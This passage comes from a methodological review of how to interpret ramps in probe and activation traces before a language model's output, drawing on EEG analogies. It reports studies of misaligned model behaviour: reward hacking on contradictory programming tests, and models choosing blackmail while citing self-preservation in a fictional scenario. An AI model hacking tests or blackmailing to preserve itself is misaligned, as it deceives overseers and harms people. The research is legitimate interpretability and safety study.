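How researchers split the data into training and test sets also matters. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so a random split of tokens puts near copies of training examples in the test set. Azizpour and colleagues kept their training and test data apart in time for this reason, and Jeay-Bizot and colleagues split theirs by trial. The equivalent for language models is to keep all tokens from a run in the same set.

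Without this precaution, a probe may learn to identify runs instead of decisions. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the tokens of a text share a constant offset. Suppose there are 40 runs, half ending in answer A and half in answer B, with 4,000 activations per token. With so many dimensions, a linear probe can generally separate the 40 offsets into any two groups. If the offsets are large compared with the changes within a run, the probe could score close to 100% on held-out tokens from the same runs, even if the answers were assigned at random. It would also succeed from the first few tokens, as if the model had decided at once. On new runs it would score about 50%. Runs that share a prompt should also stay on the same side of the train-test split, since the probe could otherwise learn which answer is most common for each prompt.

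A curve made from separately trained probes is also ambiguous because each probe may use different information, such as the difficulty of the question at long lags and the chosen answer at short ones. Training one probe at the output and applying it to earlier tokens tests whether the same pattern was already present. If that probe tracks the chosen answer, its success at lag 50 would be better evidence that the answer was already represented than the success of a new probe trained at lag 50.

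But neither outcome of this test is conclusive. A slowly changing fluctuation lets the probe succeed at earlier tokens even if the output is still undecided. A failure may only mean that the model represents the answer differently at different stages. In the listening data, the pattern kept changing even after people had heard the word and it was no longer in doubt, so a classifier trained at one moment often failed at another.

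## Where does the problem show up in plots of language models?

Few studies of language models publish a response-locked average in the strict sense. Han and colleagues publish one for a probe's accuracy before an answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) includes one for activations before a model cheats on a programming task. The accuracy curves by Boppana and colleagues are aligned differently, but they also seem to show decisions forming gradually.

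| Plot | Horizontal axis | Runs included | Quantity averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Tokens from the first mention of the answer in the conclusion | Runs with a correct answer | Accuracy of a probe for the final answer |
| Meek and colleagues, last 128 tokens | Tokens before the model calls a tool | Held-out runs, split by what the model did with the tool | Smoothed projections onto two directions |
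| Meek and colleagues, whole runs | Turns before the first cheating edit | 40 runs in which the model cheated | Mean and maximum projection in each turn |
| Boppana and colleagues | Fraction of the reasoning completed | 528 easier and 157 harder test questions | Accuracy of probes, forced answers and a text reader |

### A probe that reads the next word

In the puzzles Han and colleagues used, a model has to pick one of several named candidates, for example by following a chain of rules. The researchers switched off Qwen3.5-4B's thinking mode and asked it to write out its reasoning and finish with an answer line. It was right in 98.7% of 1,040 runs, so leaving out the wrong answers can have had little effect on the shape of the curve.

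Fluctuating activations could produce the curve described earlier, in which the probe's accuracy climbed from chance (about 18%) to 85.7% over the last sixteen tokens before the answer. By this report's own calculation, the accuracy above chance roughly fits a fluctuation that keeps 68% of its size from one token to the next.

Han and colleagues' warning about such peaks suggests another cause. Just before the model writes a name, its activations must already carry that name. When the name is the answer, a probe trained on final answers can therefore succeed by detecting the coming word. This can happen without a threshold or noise. A similar peak could appear if the model were copying someone else's text.

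To separate the coming word from the final answer, the researchers used the candidates that the model often names while reasoning but does not choose. They took the token just before the first such name, using only runs where the correct answer had not yet appeared in the reasoning. At these positions they trained the same kind of probe twice, once to identify the candidate about to be named and once to identify the final answer.

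| Model (puzzle runs) | Next name | Guessing | Final answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (353) | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (308) | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The guessing rates differ because the next name is never the final answer in this test, which leaves one fewer candidate to guess from. In both models, the probe identified the next name well but did barely better than chance at identifying the final answer.

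These probes used the last layer of Qwen3.5-4B, where the model must be ready to predict the next token. But the pattern was the same at layers 20, 24 and 28 of 32, where probes identified the next name at least 90% of the time and the final answer at most 21.2% of the time. At layer 16 they could identify neither.

A probe might also miss the final answer because it is too insensitive. To test this, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the correct candidate to the activations. The probe's accuracy was 22.1% without the added signal, 24.9% with the signal at a thirtieth of full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 97.5% at full strength. Any natural signal of the same form must therefore be very weak, though the model could still represent its answer in a form that the probe cannot read.

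This control covers only the tokens before other names, so it does not prove that the upcoming word caused the whole climb before the answer. That explanation is least certain for the rise already visible four tokens before the answer. The model may already have begun a phrase such as "the answer is", which would make the name predictable several tokens ahead, but the study did not test this.

Accuracy fell again just after the answer. The imminent-word explanation predicts this fall because the word is no longer imminent, but noise would also produce it because a fluctuation fades on both sides of its peak. A lasting state of commitment should have kept the answer readable, if the probe could read that state.

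### A setting where the final answer was easier to read

The imminent word does not always dominate. Han and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on, using questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice set that mostly tests recall. They tested every position in the reasoning where the first option letter to appear in the next 64 tokens was not the model's final answer. At these positions, the probe beat its baseline by 23 percentage points for the next letter and by 63 points for the final answer.

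Several checks suggest that this probe tracked the model's choice. It predicted the final answer 40 points better than its baseline even before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%.

The 23 and 63 points are not directly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a run while the next letter keeps changing. Choosing one fixed letter per question would correctly predict at most 57.7% of the next letters. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't measure how much information the activations contain about each.

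The puzzle and MMLU experiments differed in the model, the task, the type of probe and the choice of positions. Han and colleagues tried to find which difference reversed the result, but the probes for the next name did not train properly on the puzzles under the new method. Two earlier attempts at the follow-up, with other models, had also failed validity checks. So the imminent word has been shown to be an explanation in some settings, but researchers have to test for it in each new one. An answer that a probe can read early may also be only a leaning that later reasoning could overturn.

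The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour directly. They first pushed its activations towards a different candidate just before it wrote its answer, but this changed none of 400 answers. They had planned this test as a check that the method worked, so they drew no conclusion from the failure.

In a second, exploratory test, they took the activations from just before the model named one candidate and inserted them just before it named another. The next name changed to match the inserted activations in 70.0% of runs, compared with 8.6% when the activations came from a random position in the same run. The final answer changed in 0.5% of runs, compared with 0.3% without intervention. This fits the idea that the next name and the final answer are separate. But as Han and colleagues point out, activations from just before a name should be able to produce that name. The model also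 almost always solves these puzzles, so it may have recovered from the wrong name.

### The first word of a refusal

Refusals could be especially prone to this effect because they often begin with the same few words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish Qwen3-1.7B's refusals from its wrong answers, then passed the probe's direction through the model's output layer to see which tokens it favoured. The top ten were all forms of "as", and the eleventh was "there". Nearly all of the refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and "there" was the second most common opening.

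A trace along this direction, aligned to the start of the refusal, would probably climb because the model was about to write "as". The difference between the average activations for the two groups gave another direction, which reflected the topic and how recent the information was. Two directions that both separate refusals from other answers could therefore produce ramps for different reasons.

*Why2Speak* (2026) shows how late such a rise can come. It probed a model at four points in its reasoning for whether it would act or abstain. The AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68 after 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning, about the same as the 0.631 for a probe given only text. At the end it was 0.976. A line joining these points would rise steadily across the last quarter, even if the whole change happened in the last few tokens. *Why2Speak* cautions that activations at the end may contain information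 copied from the explanation the model has just written.

### A direction that tracks the end of a turn

Meek and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a task marked as solved without solving it. They used 103 runs of Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks with contradictory tests, which no legitimate program can pass. The model hacked the tests in 42 runs. Each run could last up to 120 turns, and in a typical turn the model reasoned and then called a tool, for example to edit a file or submit its program.

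Another model labelled short passages of the reasoning as heading towards a hack, declining to hack, or neither. For each of the first two labels, the researchers subtracted the average activation in the rest of the run from the average in the labelled passages, which gave a hacking direction and a declining direction. The two directions partly agreed, with a cosine of 0.35 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), though they might be expected to be opposites. Both kinds of passage tend to come late in a turn, just before the model calls a tool, so a climb along the hacking direction might only reflect the turn ending.

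To study this shared part, the team built an "approach-to-action direction" by comparing tokens 20 to 60 before the end of a turn's reasoning with tokens more than 200 before the end. They left out turns that contained any hacking or declining passage, and balanced the two groups by how far into the turn the tokens fell. In 8 runs set aside for validation, the direction separated the groups with an AUC of 0.74. A classifier using only the token's position in the turn reached 0.56.

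If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.74 puts their means about 0.9 standard deviations apart (my calculation). That gap would be easy to see in an average, but a single token would often be misclassified.

Balancing the groups by token position still leaves them with turns of different lengths. A token 250 tokens into a turn can be 20 to 60 tokens from the end only if the turn is 270 to 310 tokens long, and more than 200 tokens from the end only if the turn is longer than 450 tokens. So the direction could partly reflect whether a turn is short or long, which might be evident well before the turn ends. A researcher could check whether the projection rises within individual turns or is already higher at the start of short ones.

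Translating the approach-to-action direction into tokens gave mostly line breaks and end-of-text markers. This seems to fit the imminent-word explanation, but the direction was built from tokens at least 20 tokens before the end of the turn. Those tokens must therefore carry some information about the coming end, beyond what is needed to produce the next token.

The average activations moved along this direction both in turns that ended in a hack and in turns that ended in an honest submission, so a ramp along it before a hack is not evidence that the model was deciding to hack. Similarly, the averaged EEG in the slideshow experiment climbed before both automatic slide changes and button presses. Movement along a second direction, at right angles to the first, did depend on how the turn ended.

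Meek and colleagues plotted these movements as average paths over the last 128 tokens before the model called a tool. They smoothed the paths twice with a trailing average, which cannot make a change appear early. The average gives older tokens less weight, with a half-life of 1.5·log₂(d) tokens, where d is the number of tokens before the tool call. That is 10.5 tokens at d = 128, 6 at d = 16 and zero at the last token (own arithmetic).

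The smoothing weakens towards the end, so the smoothed path lags behind the activations at first and then catches up. A jump 100 tokens before the tool call would take over 20 tokens to reach half its height in the path, while a jump four tokens before the call would appear in full by the last token. A steady rise would seem to speed up as the tool call approached. The path can show where the average activations ended up, but a late acceleration could come from the smoothing.

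### Brief spikes before a hack

Meek and colleagues subtracted the declining direction from the hacking direction to get a direction that distinguishes hacking from declining. They noticed that the projection onto this direction was especially volatile before the model wrote about hacking or carried out a hack, so they compared the maximum projection in a stretch of reasoning with the mean to see whether hacks follow brief spikes or a sustained shift.

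One plot shows the mean and maximum projection for each turn, averaged over 40 runs aligned to the turn with the first hacking edit. A rise in this plot could have several explanations. The projection may respond to repeated test failures, which would probably build up over a run whether or not a hack followed. Runs that hack early also have few turns before the edit, so they drop out of the average at longer lags.

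Another problem with the maximum is that it tends to increase with the number of values. The highest of 100 independent values from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is on average 3.2 (own arithmetic). Activations at neighbouring tokens are not independent, which weakens the effect, but the maximum could still increase if the model's turns grew longer before a hack.

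Part of the climb may also come from the choice of runs, because the plot reuses runs from which the researchers built the direction. They chose the direction to separate hacking passages from others in those runs. Of the 42 runs that ended in a hack, 24 belonged to that set, so at least 22 of the 40 runs in the plot must come from it (own arithmetic).

Another comparison avoids several of these problems. The researchers compared the last 128 tokens before a tool call in held-out runs, across turns that ended in a hacking edit, an honest submission or neither. They took the mean and maximum over windows of 20 tokens, so longer turns had no advantage. They also tested how well each measure predicts whether the next tool call is a hacking edit, after accounting for the turn number, the amount of earlier reasoning and the number of earlier submissions. The maximum was consistently more informative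 than the mean.

This is evidence that the trace helps predict a hack, and that short peaks contain much of the information. So a smooth average before a hack may hide spikes that occur at different lags in different runs. However, the projection could spike because the model has just written a sentence about its planned hack. The direction comes from passages of that kind, and translating it into tokens gave words such as "trick" and "disguised". None of the three control variables measures the content of the reasoning, so a text-only classifier would be a useful comparison.

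The team also changed the projection while the model was working. Without intervention, the model hacked in 27% of 60 attempts. With the projection capped at −8, it hacked in 3% and solved about as many of the ordinary tasks as before. This is stronger evidence than a ramp is that activity along the direction influences hacking. It doesn't show that the spikes in particular matter, because lowering the projection by 2 at every token also reduced hacking to 3%.

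### What a gradual accuracy curve can mean

Boppana and colleagues plot the accuracy of three methods against the fraction of the reasoning completed, so their plots don't place the output at time zero. The methods are a probe, forced answering, and a separate language model that reads the reasoning so far and infers which answer the first model has settled on. On MMLU, forced answers were accurate from the beginning, like the probes described earlier, while the separate model caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

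The researchers read this as real reasoning on the harder questions, with each step adding information about the answer. That may be correct for the runs as a group. But, as in the earlier four-option example, the same climb could come from runs that each jump from guessing to certainty at a random point. If the jump is equally likely at every point, the average is a straight line from 25% to 100%, just as it would be if confidence grew steadily in every run (own arithmetic). Halfway through, average accuracy is 62.5% whether half of the runs are certain and half are still guessing, or every run is 62.5% confident.

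Boppana and colleagues report that the probes for DeepSeek-R1 were well calibrated, which makes a rising average even less informative about the shape of single runs. If a probe is calibrated, its accuracy equals the average probability it gives its top choice. If it also uses the evidence fully, that average, like the selected forecasts described earlier, can only rise or stay level, whether the evidence arrives in small steps or all at once (own arithmetic).

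The type of probe may also make a brief signal look like a lasting state. A linear probe, which used one token at a time, reached only 31.9% accuracy on MMLU. The main results come from an attention probe, which combines information from all tokens up to the current one and averaged 88.0%. If the answer became readable at one token and then disappeared from later activations, the attention probe could still use that earlier token. If these signals came at different points in different runs, the average would climb gradually.

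The DeepSeek-R1 results on MMLU also mix different kinds of run. In 215 of 522 runs, the probe's confidence in its final answer stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These runs can add almost nothing to a rise in the average, so any rise must come almost entirely from the other 59%, where it is about 1.7 times as large (own arithmetic). In one of the researchers' examples, a question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe's confidence is almost flat from the start. In another, about Python, the probe gave high confidence to one answer, then switched when the model's reasoning brought up a difference between two versions of the language.

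To compare the methods, Boppana and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to each method's accuracies in bins of 5%, then averaged the differences in slope. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the probe and the text reader was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. This measures whether the two methods improved by similar amounts. It doesn't measure whether they improved gradually, because a quadratic smooths out jumps. For example, if accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through, the best-fitting quadratic is a straight line (own arithmetic).

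Probe quality doesn't fully explain the slow climb on GPQA-Diamond. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, which could have lowered their accuracy, but forced answering, which needs no probe, also improved gradually. In two smaller models, forced-answer accuracy on MMLU fell during the second half of the reasoning, while the probes could still identify the final answer towards the end. The researchers suspect that these models, when interrupted, give a plausible answer based on the current step, which may differ from the one they would eventually give.

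### Commitment that is visible only in hindsight

Some studies find a commitment point in each run, rather than averaging scores, and plot how many runs have passed it. This can also create a ramp. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) defines commitment as the point from which forced answers are correct at every check, so one wrong answer afterwards cancels it. The study found that commitment was concentrated near the end of runs.

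Even constant accuracy would give such a result. Suppose a forced answer is correct 90% of the time at each of 20 checks, independently of the others. The share of runs that count as committed is then 12% at the first check, 35% at the eleventh, 59% at the sixteenth and 90% at the last (own arithmetic). The curve steepens towards the output because fewer checks remain at which a mistake could occur. In the study, however, accuracy also fell after the prompt, so the definition alone does not explain the late commitment points.

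*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a similar definition for agents that choose whether to move left, right, up or down. It forced a choice at successive points in the reasoning and took the earliest point after which the preferred move never changed. It also looked for a sentence that stated the final move and was not followed by one mentioning a different move. Only 753 of 1,276 decisions had such a sentence, so a plot aligned to these sentences would leave out the other 41%, perhaps including many in which the model kept wavering or never stated its choice.

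Noise can also make commitment seem early. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* tracks the difference between a model's scores for "yes" and "no". It places commitment at the first point where the eventual answer leads by a sufficient margin and never loses that lead before the model reveals it. If this difference were a random walk starting at zero, and its final sign determined the answer, the sign would never change after the halfway point in half of all runs, or after the first quarter in a third of them (own arithmetic). The required margin would make commitment somewhat later, but many runs would still seem to commit long before the answer, even though only chance kept the preference from reversing.

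### Backtracking, refusal and deception

Reasoning models often write "wait" when they backtrack. *Oops, Wait* (2026) plots where this word falls relative to a jump in the probability of the answer, with the jump at time zero. The plot therefore shows when the word tends to appear, but not what happens inside the model before it writes the word.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the activations before "wait" and found a small set of features that raise or lower the word's probability. Changing these features led to different kinds of reasoning, such as starting again or double-checking. The soft-threshold model requires features like these, because a random change in one of them could make "wait" more likely. But their influence on the word does not show that random variation explains when models backtrack.

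Boppana and colleagues tested whether changes in a probe's confidence come shortly before backtracking, reconsiderations or sudden realisations. They compared the ten steps after a change of at least 20 percentage points with stretches that contained no such change. In GPT-OSS's answers to MMLU questions, reconsiderations followed 59% of the changes but occurred in 35% of the other stretches. On GPQA-Diamond, the relation was reversed, and the results depended heavily on the window size and the threshold. They found no consistent pattern across models and question sets.

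Even the positive result could come from differences between runs. A difficult question may produce both unstable confidence and frequent reconsiderations. Stretches that follow a change in confidence would then come mostly from difficult questions, so they would contain more reconsiderations even if the timing of the changes and the reconsiderations were unrelated. Comparing stretches within the same run would remove much of this effect.

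The closest plot for refusal is in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), which followed a refusal probe's score from the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models that did poorly on safety tests, the score stayed high for much of the reasoning, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the output. In some safer models, the score dropped little or not at all, and could even rise. The drop occurred in the fixed tokens that close the reasoning, so part of it may reflect a change in what the probe measures at those tokens. When the researchers cut the reasoning short by inserting the closing token, the score dropped less and the models refused more often, which suggests that the preceding reasoning contributed to the drop.

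*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) restarts the reasoning after each sentence and generates ten continuations to see how many end in refusal, rather than aligning activations to a refusal. It uses only prompts for which different chains of thought lead to different outcomes, but any one complete chain nearly always leads to the same outcome. This selection makes it easier to see where in the reasoning refusals develop, but the results may not apply to prompts that the model would refuse regardless of its reasoning.

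A search of recent preprints found no plot of activations aligned to the start of a deceptive statement, and no direct test of whether threshold noise produces a ramp in a language model. The search did not cover blogs and forums, where some interpretability research first appears. For now, support for the noise explanation in language models comes from the mathematics, measurements showing that activations stay correlated over time, and evidence that some features make particular outputs more likely. The imminent-word explanation has more direct support, because Han and colleagues tested it on the same model and puzzles that produced their ramp.

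## What do alignment to the prompt and runs without the output add?

A researcher can avoid the selection built into a response-locked average by measuring time from the prompt and keeping every run, including those that never produce the output.

### Averaging every run from the prompt

A prompt-locked average over all runs can distinguish a real drift from noise. Suppose the trace is a random walk with steps of size 1. Without drift, its mean stays at zero and its standard deviation grows with the square root of time, to 10 after 100 tokens and 20 after 400. Adding a drift of 0.1 per token doesn't change these standard deviations, but it raises the mean to 10 after 100 tokens and 40 after 400 (own arithmetic). With 400 runs, the standard error of the mean at token 100 is only 0.5, so the rise would be obvious. The same drift was almost invisible in the last few dozen tokens of the response-locked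 average.

Autoregressive noise also has a flat mean, but its spread across traces levels off. If φ = 0.95 and every trace starts at its mean, the standard deviation reaches 80% of its final value after ten tokens and 99% after forty (my calculation).

If runs stop at the output, the researcher must choose how to handle the values missing afterward. A driftless walk reaches a level of 20 within 400 tokens in about 32% of runs. If the average leaves out these finished runs, it falls to about −9, because only the lower runs remain. For a random walk, holding each finished run at its last value keeps the mean at zero. For noise that returns to a fixed mean, the held values would make the average rise, so the researcher should compare the curve with a simulation of the same procedure.

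Dropping the runs without the output spoils the test. The table shows the driftless walk again, with finished runs held at 20.

| Tokens after the prompt (own arithmetic) | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach 20 by token 400 | 0 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 20 |
| Runs that do not | 0 | −3.5 | −6.3 | −9.3 |
| All runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row looks like a strong drift, but it comes entirely from selection by outcome.

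A flat mean does not rule out drift, because some runs may drift up and others down. If half of the runs drift by 0.1 per token towards one answer and half towards the other, the mean stays at zero, but the standard deviation after 400 tokens is 45 instead of 20 (own arithmetic). The spread is therefore worth plotting as well as the mean. A rising mean is also ambiguous, since a trace might rise as the text gets longer whether or not an output is coming.

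Prompt-locked averages still smear late events that come at different tokens in different runs, so it is worth plotting both averages.

### Responses to the prompt that look like a ramp

Activity triggered by the prompt can also make a response-locked average climb before the output. Suppose every trace has a bump of height 1 at token 30 and is otherwise zero. The output comes at token 31 in 40% of runs, token 32 in 30%, token 33 in 20% and token 34 in 10%. The response-locked average then climbs steadily, from 0.1 at lag 4 to 0.2 at lag 3, 0.3 at lag 2 and 0.4 at lag 1 (own arithmetic), even though the bump is unrelated to the output.

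Comparing fast and slow runs can help distinguish a response to the prompt from evidence accumulating toward a threshold. The researcher splits the runs at the median latency (the number of tokens from the prompt to the output) and plots a response-locked average for each half. A response to the prompt will peak more tokens before the output in the slow half than in the fast half. If evidence accumulates from the prompt until it reaches a threshold, both halves should peak near the output, but the slow half should climb more gradually.

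Frömer and colleagues made this comparison with EEG recordings from 39 people, who had up to four seconds to choose between two consumer goods. They measured the centroparietal positivity, a voltage over the top and back of the head that many researchers read as a sign of accumulating evidence. It peaked well before the response, and the gap was longer in slow trials. When the researchers sorted single trials by response time, they found a positive voltage about 350 milliseconds after the goods appeared, in both fast and slow trials.

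They then kept only the trials with response times under 1.25 seconds, similar to those in earlier studies. The peaks moved closer to the response, and the climb was shallower in slower trials, a pattern like the usual sign of accumulation. A second dataset, also from 39 people, gave the same result.

The slopes in such a split are less informative than the positions of the peaks. A run is often fast because its noise happened to rise early, so the fast half will climb more steeply from the prompt even without drift.

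### Separating overlapping responses by regression

Regression can estimate the two kinds of activity together. It treats each trace as a sum,

xᵢ(t) = S(t) + R(Tᵢ − t) + noise,

where S is a curve tied to the prompt and R is a curve tied to the output. The regression has one coefficient for each token after the prompt and one for each lag, and fits them all at once. This works only because latencies vary. If the output always came at token 40, token 30 would always be at lag 10, and no analysis could tell S from R. In the bump example, a single bump in S at token 30 explains every run exactly, so R can be flat.

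Frömer and colleagues applied this method to four older datasets, one on choosing snacks and three on judging images. A standard response-locked analysis showed signs of accumulation in all four, but no significant response-locked sign remained after the regression. The researchers concluded that most of the pattern had come from overlap with responses to the stimulus.

The regression assumes that each component keeps the same shape and duration in every trial. O'Connell and colleagues object that real accumulation would break this assumption, because accumulation starts at the stimulus, ends at the response, and so takes longer in slow trials. They simulated accumulation as a ramp and ran the same regression on it. The regression assigned the beginning of the ramp to the stimulus and the end to the response, so its estimates showed much less difference between fast and slow trials than the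 simulation contained.

In their own simulations, Frömer and colleagues could always recover the signs of accumulation from one component or the other. O'Connell and colleagues reply that a signal split between two components may be too weak to reach significance in either. This makes the null result in the older datasets hard to interpret.

The two groups disagree less about the experiment with consumer goods. O'Connell and colleagues accept that its response-locked curves, plotted by response time, are compelling evidence that the signal does not track the choice between the goods, and suggest that it may reflect recognising the items instead. Frömer and colleagues accept that overlap alone cannot easily explain why a brief change in a stimulus alters the signal's build-up. In *Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates*, evidence arrived in separate samples,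 and the signal was mostly a brief response to each sample rather than a build-up over the trial. Many brief responses at varying times could also average into a ramp.

The regression can include other events. *Song Familiarity Relies on Evidence Accumulation* used it to separate activity evoked by individual notes from activity tied to the listener's response. For a language model, the extra events could be sentence breaks or the results of tool calls. Before interpreting a flat R, a researcher should check whether the regression would also flatten a simulated ramp that stretches from the prompt to the output.

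### Pseudo-events in runs without the output

A run without the output has no natural time zero, so the researcher has to assign one. For each such run, they draw a latency at random from the runs that did produce the output and place a pseudo-event at that token. They then average the output-free runs around their pseudo-events. Drawing latencies from runs with the same prompt gives a closer match, and repeating the draw many times shows how much the curve depends on chance. The automatic slide changes in the matched-control brain experiment followed the same principle.

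If the output-free runs in the bump example also have a bump at token 30, their average around the pseudo-events climbs from 0.1 to 0.4 too, and the difference between the two groups is zero. Like other matched controls, pseudo-events do not remove a ramp caused by noise triggering the output.

An output-free run can be too short for the latency drawn for it. For example, a run of 150 tokens has no room for a pseudo-event at token 300. If the researcher redraws the latency until it fits, the pseudo-events will come too early on average. It is better to draw the latency first and then pick an output-free run that is long enough.

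### The forward test

The forward test measures how often the output follows once the score reaches a set level. The researcher chooses the level and a number of tokens, k, using runs that will not be part of the test. In each test run, they find the first token at which the score reaches the level, then check whether the output comes within the next k tokens. If it does not, the crossing is a false alarm. They count only the first crossing so that one long stretch of high scores is not counted many times.

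Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs produce the output, and k is 20. The score reaches the level in 400 runs. The output follows within 20 tokens in 60 of these, comes later in 20, and never comes in 320. The remaining 20 outputs occur in runs where the score never reaches the level.

Only 15% of the crossings were followed by an output within 20 tokens, and the other 85% were false alarms. The score looks better if we count only the runs that had an output, because in 60% of those it first reached the level in the 20 tokens before the output.

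Whether 15% is high depends on how often outputs occur anyway. For each crossing, the researcher therefore picks a comparison run that is at the same token, has not yet produced the output, and has not yet reached the level. The counts might look like this:

| Invented counts | Output within 20 tokens | No output within 20 tokens | Share with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reaches the level | 60 | 340 | 15% |
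| Comparison runs at the same token | 8 | 392 | 2% |

A crossing makes the output about seven times as likely, so the score helps predict it. But the output follows only 15% of crossings, so it is not settled at the crossing.

The comparison runs can include ones that produce the output later, unlike the runs used for pseudo-events. Excluding those runs would use information that isn't available at the moment of the crossing. The researcher should also report results for several levels and values of k. A score that succeeds only one or two tokens ahead may just be detecting the word the model is about to write, so it helps to separately count the outputs that come at least ten tokens after the crossing.

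### Resampling from a prefix

A researcher can restart a language model from any prefix (the text of a run up to some point), which is impossible with a brain. The share of continuations that contain the output estimates its probability at that point, as in Du and colleagues' study of mathematical solutions. This needs no similar runs for comparison, but the continuations must use the original sampling settings. The standard error is at most 5 percentage points with 100 continuations and at most 9 with 30. Even if all 100 contain the output, the true probability could be as low as 97% (own arithmetic).

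In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this at every token of answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At each position, they took up to ten possible next tokens with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. They weighted the resulting answers by how likely the model was to produce each path. Analyzing each answer took about a million tokens and cost about $2, so they tested only 30 questions in each of seven tasks.

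In one example, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". From then on, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. The model's final answer looked certain at the last token, but at the first token no answer had a probability above about 40%.

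Such abrupt changes were common in some tasks and rare in others. A statistical model detected at least one in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of answers to MMLU questions, and none of the answers to a coin-flip puzzle.

If an outcome depends on which token the software happens to draw, the model's state before the draw cannot contain a commitment to that outcome. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this point about guessing games, in which a user asks a model what number it chose several turns ago. The model may settle on a number only when it answers. The paper's term for mistaking that answer for evidence of an earlier choice is "deferred commitment".

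Resampling can also measure the effect of what a model has written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they took a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it after each sentence, removed the hint from the prompt, and generated 100 continuations. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer rose with later cuts, usually gradually.

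This shows that the text alone carried much of the hint's influence, because the hint was no longer in the model's input. The rise is harder to interpret, since the researchers chose only chains that ended in the hinted answer. Running the same procedure on chains generated with the hint that ended in another answer would show how much of the rise comes from this selection.

In a separate experiment, Macar and colleagues resampled runs in which four models decided to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario, looking for continuations in which the content of a given sentence never came back. Removing a statement about self-preservation in this way hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, while removing a statement of the plan had a larger effect. A trace that tracks talk of self-preservation might well rise before the decision to blackmail, but these results suggest that such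 talk has little influence on the decision.

Because resampling takes a lot of compute, Bigelow and colleagues suggest that activations might be used to predict where answers will change. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* shows that simple readouts of the activations can identify which answer a model's continuations tend to give, even when that answer is wrong. But the relevant direction in the activations differs between conditions, so a readout trained in one condition may fail in another.

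### Predicting success after four tokens

Some studies read activations at fixed points from the start, which avoids selecting them by the timing of the output. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) tested whether activations early in the reasoning predict a correct answer. He gave two models with 8 billion parameters 1,500 mathematics problems, half easy and half hard, and trained a separate probe at each of ten prefix lengths. After four tokens of reasoning, the AUC was 0.84.

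David interprets this as early self-assessment by the model, but much of it could come from the difficulty of the question. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. Predicting success only from whether a problem was easy or hard would give an AUC of 0.77 (own arithmetic). The probe's AUC was 0.77 within the easy problems and 0.72 within the hard ones, so it also used information beyond the easy/hard split. That information could be finer differences in difficulty, since each group covered two difficulty levels and many topics. David compared the probe with next-token uncertainty and prefix length, but neither is a good measure of how hard a question is.

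The models could write at most 512 tokens, and 566 runs were cut off at that limit. If runs cut off without an answer counted as wrong, the probe may have partly predicted which problems need long solutions.

The probe did worse at longer prefixes. David attributes this to the easier runs finishing first, which left mostly hard problems. Within each difficulty group, accuracy stayed nearly constant. Unequal run lengths therefore also affect this plot, which starts from the prompt.

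*How Language Models Fail* (2026) also counts tokens from the start. It measures the model's uncertainty over the first T tokens and calls the value of T at which this uncertainty best predicts failure the "commitment point". This point describes a group of runs, and individual runs need not commit there. Predictions could also get worse at larger T simply because averaging over more tokens dilutes an early signal.

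### Reading the answer before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict a model's answer before it had written any reasoning. They gave five small instruction-tuned models four kinds of yes-or-no question and read the activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Let's think step by step". They built each probe from the difference between the average activations before "yes" and "no" answers to 500 questions, and tested it on another 500.

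| Task | AUC across the five models | Average accuracy gain from reasoning (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1 point |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 | 0 points |
| Judging statements about sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 10 points |

The answer was easiest to predict in the tasks where reasoning helped least. The smallest Qwen model got 67.2% of the anachronism questions right with reasoning. If its errors were evenly balanced, a perfect detector of correct answers would predict the model's own answers with an AUC of roughly 0.67 (own arithmetic). The probe's AUC was 0.988, so it must have predicted most of the model's mistakes too, rather than simply detecting the correct answer from the question.

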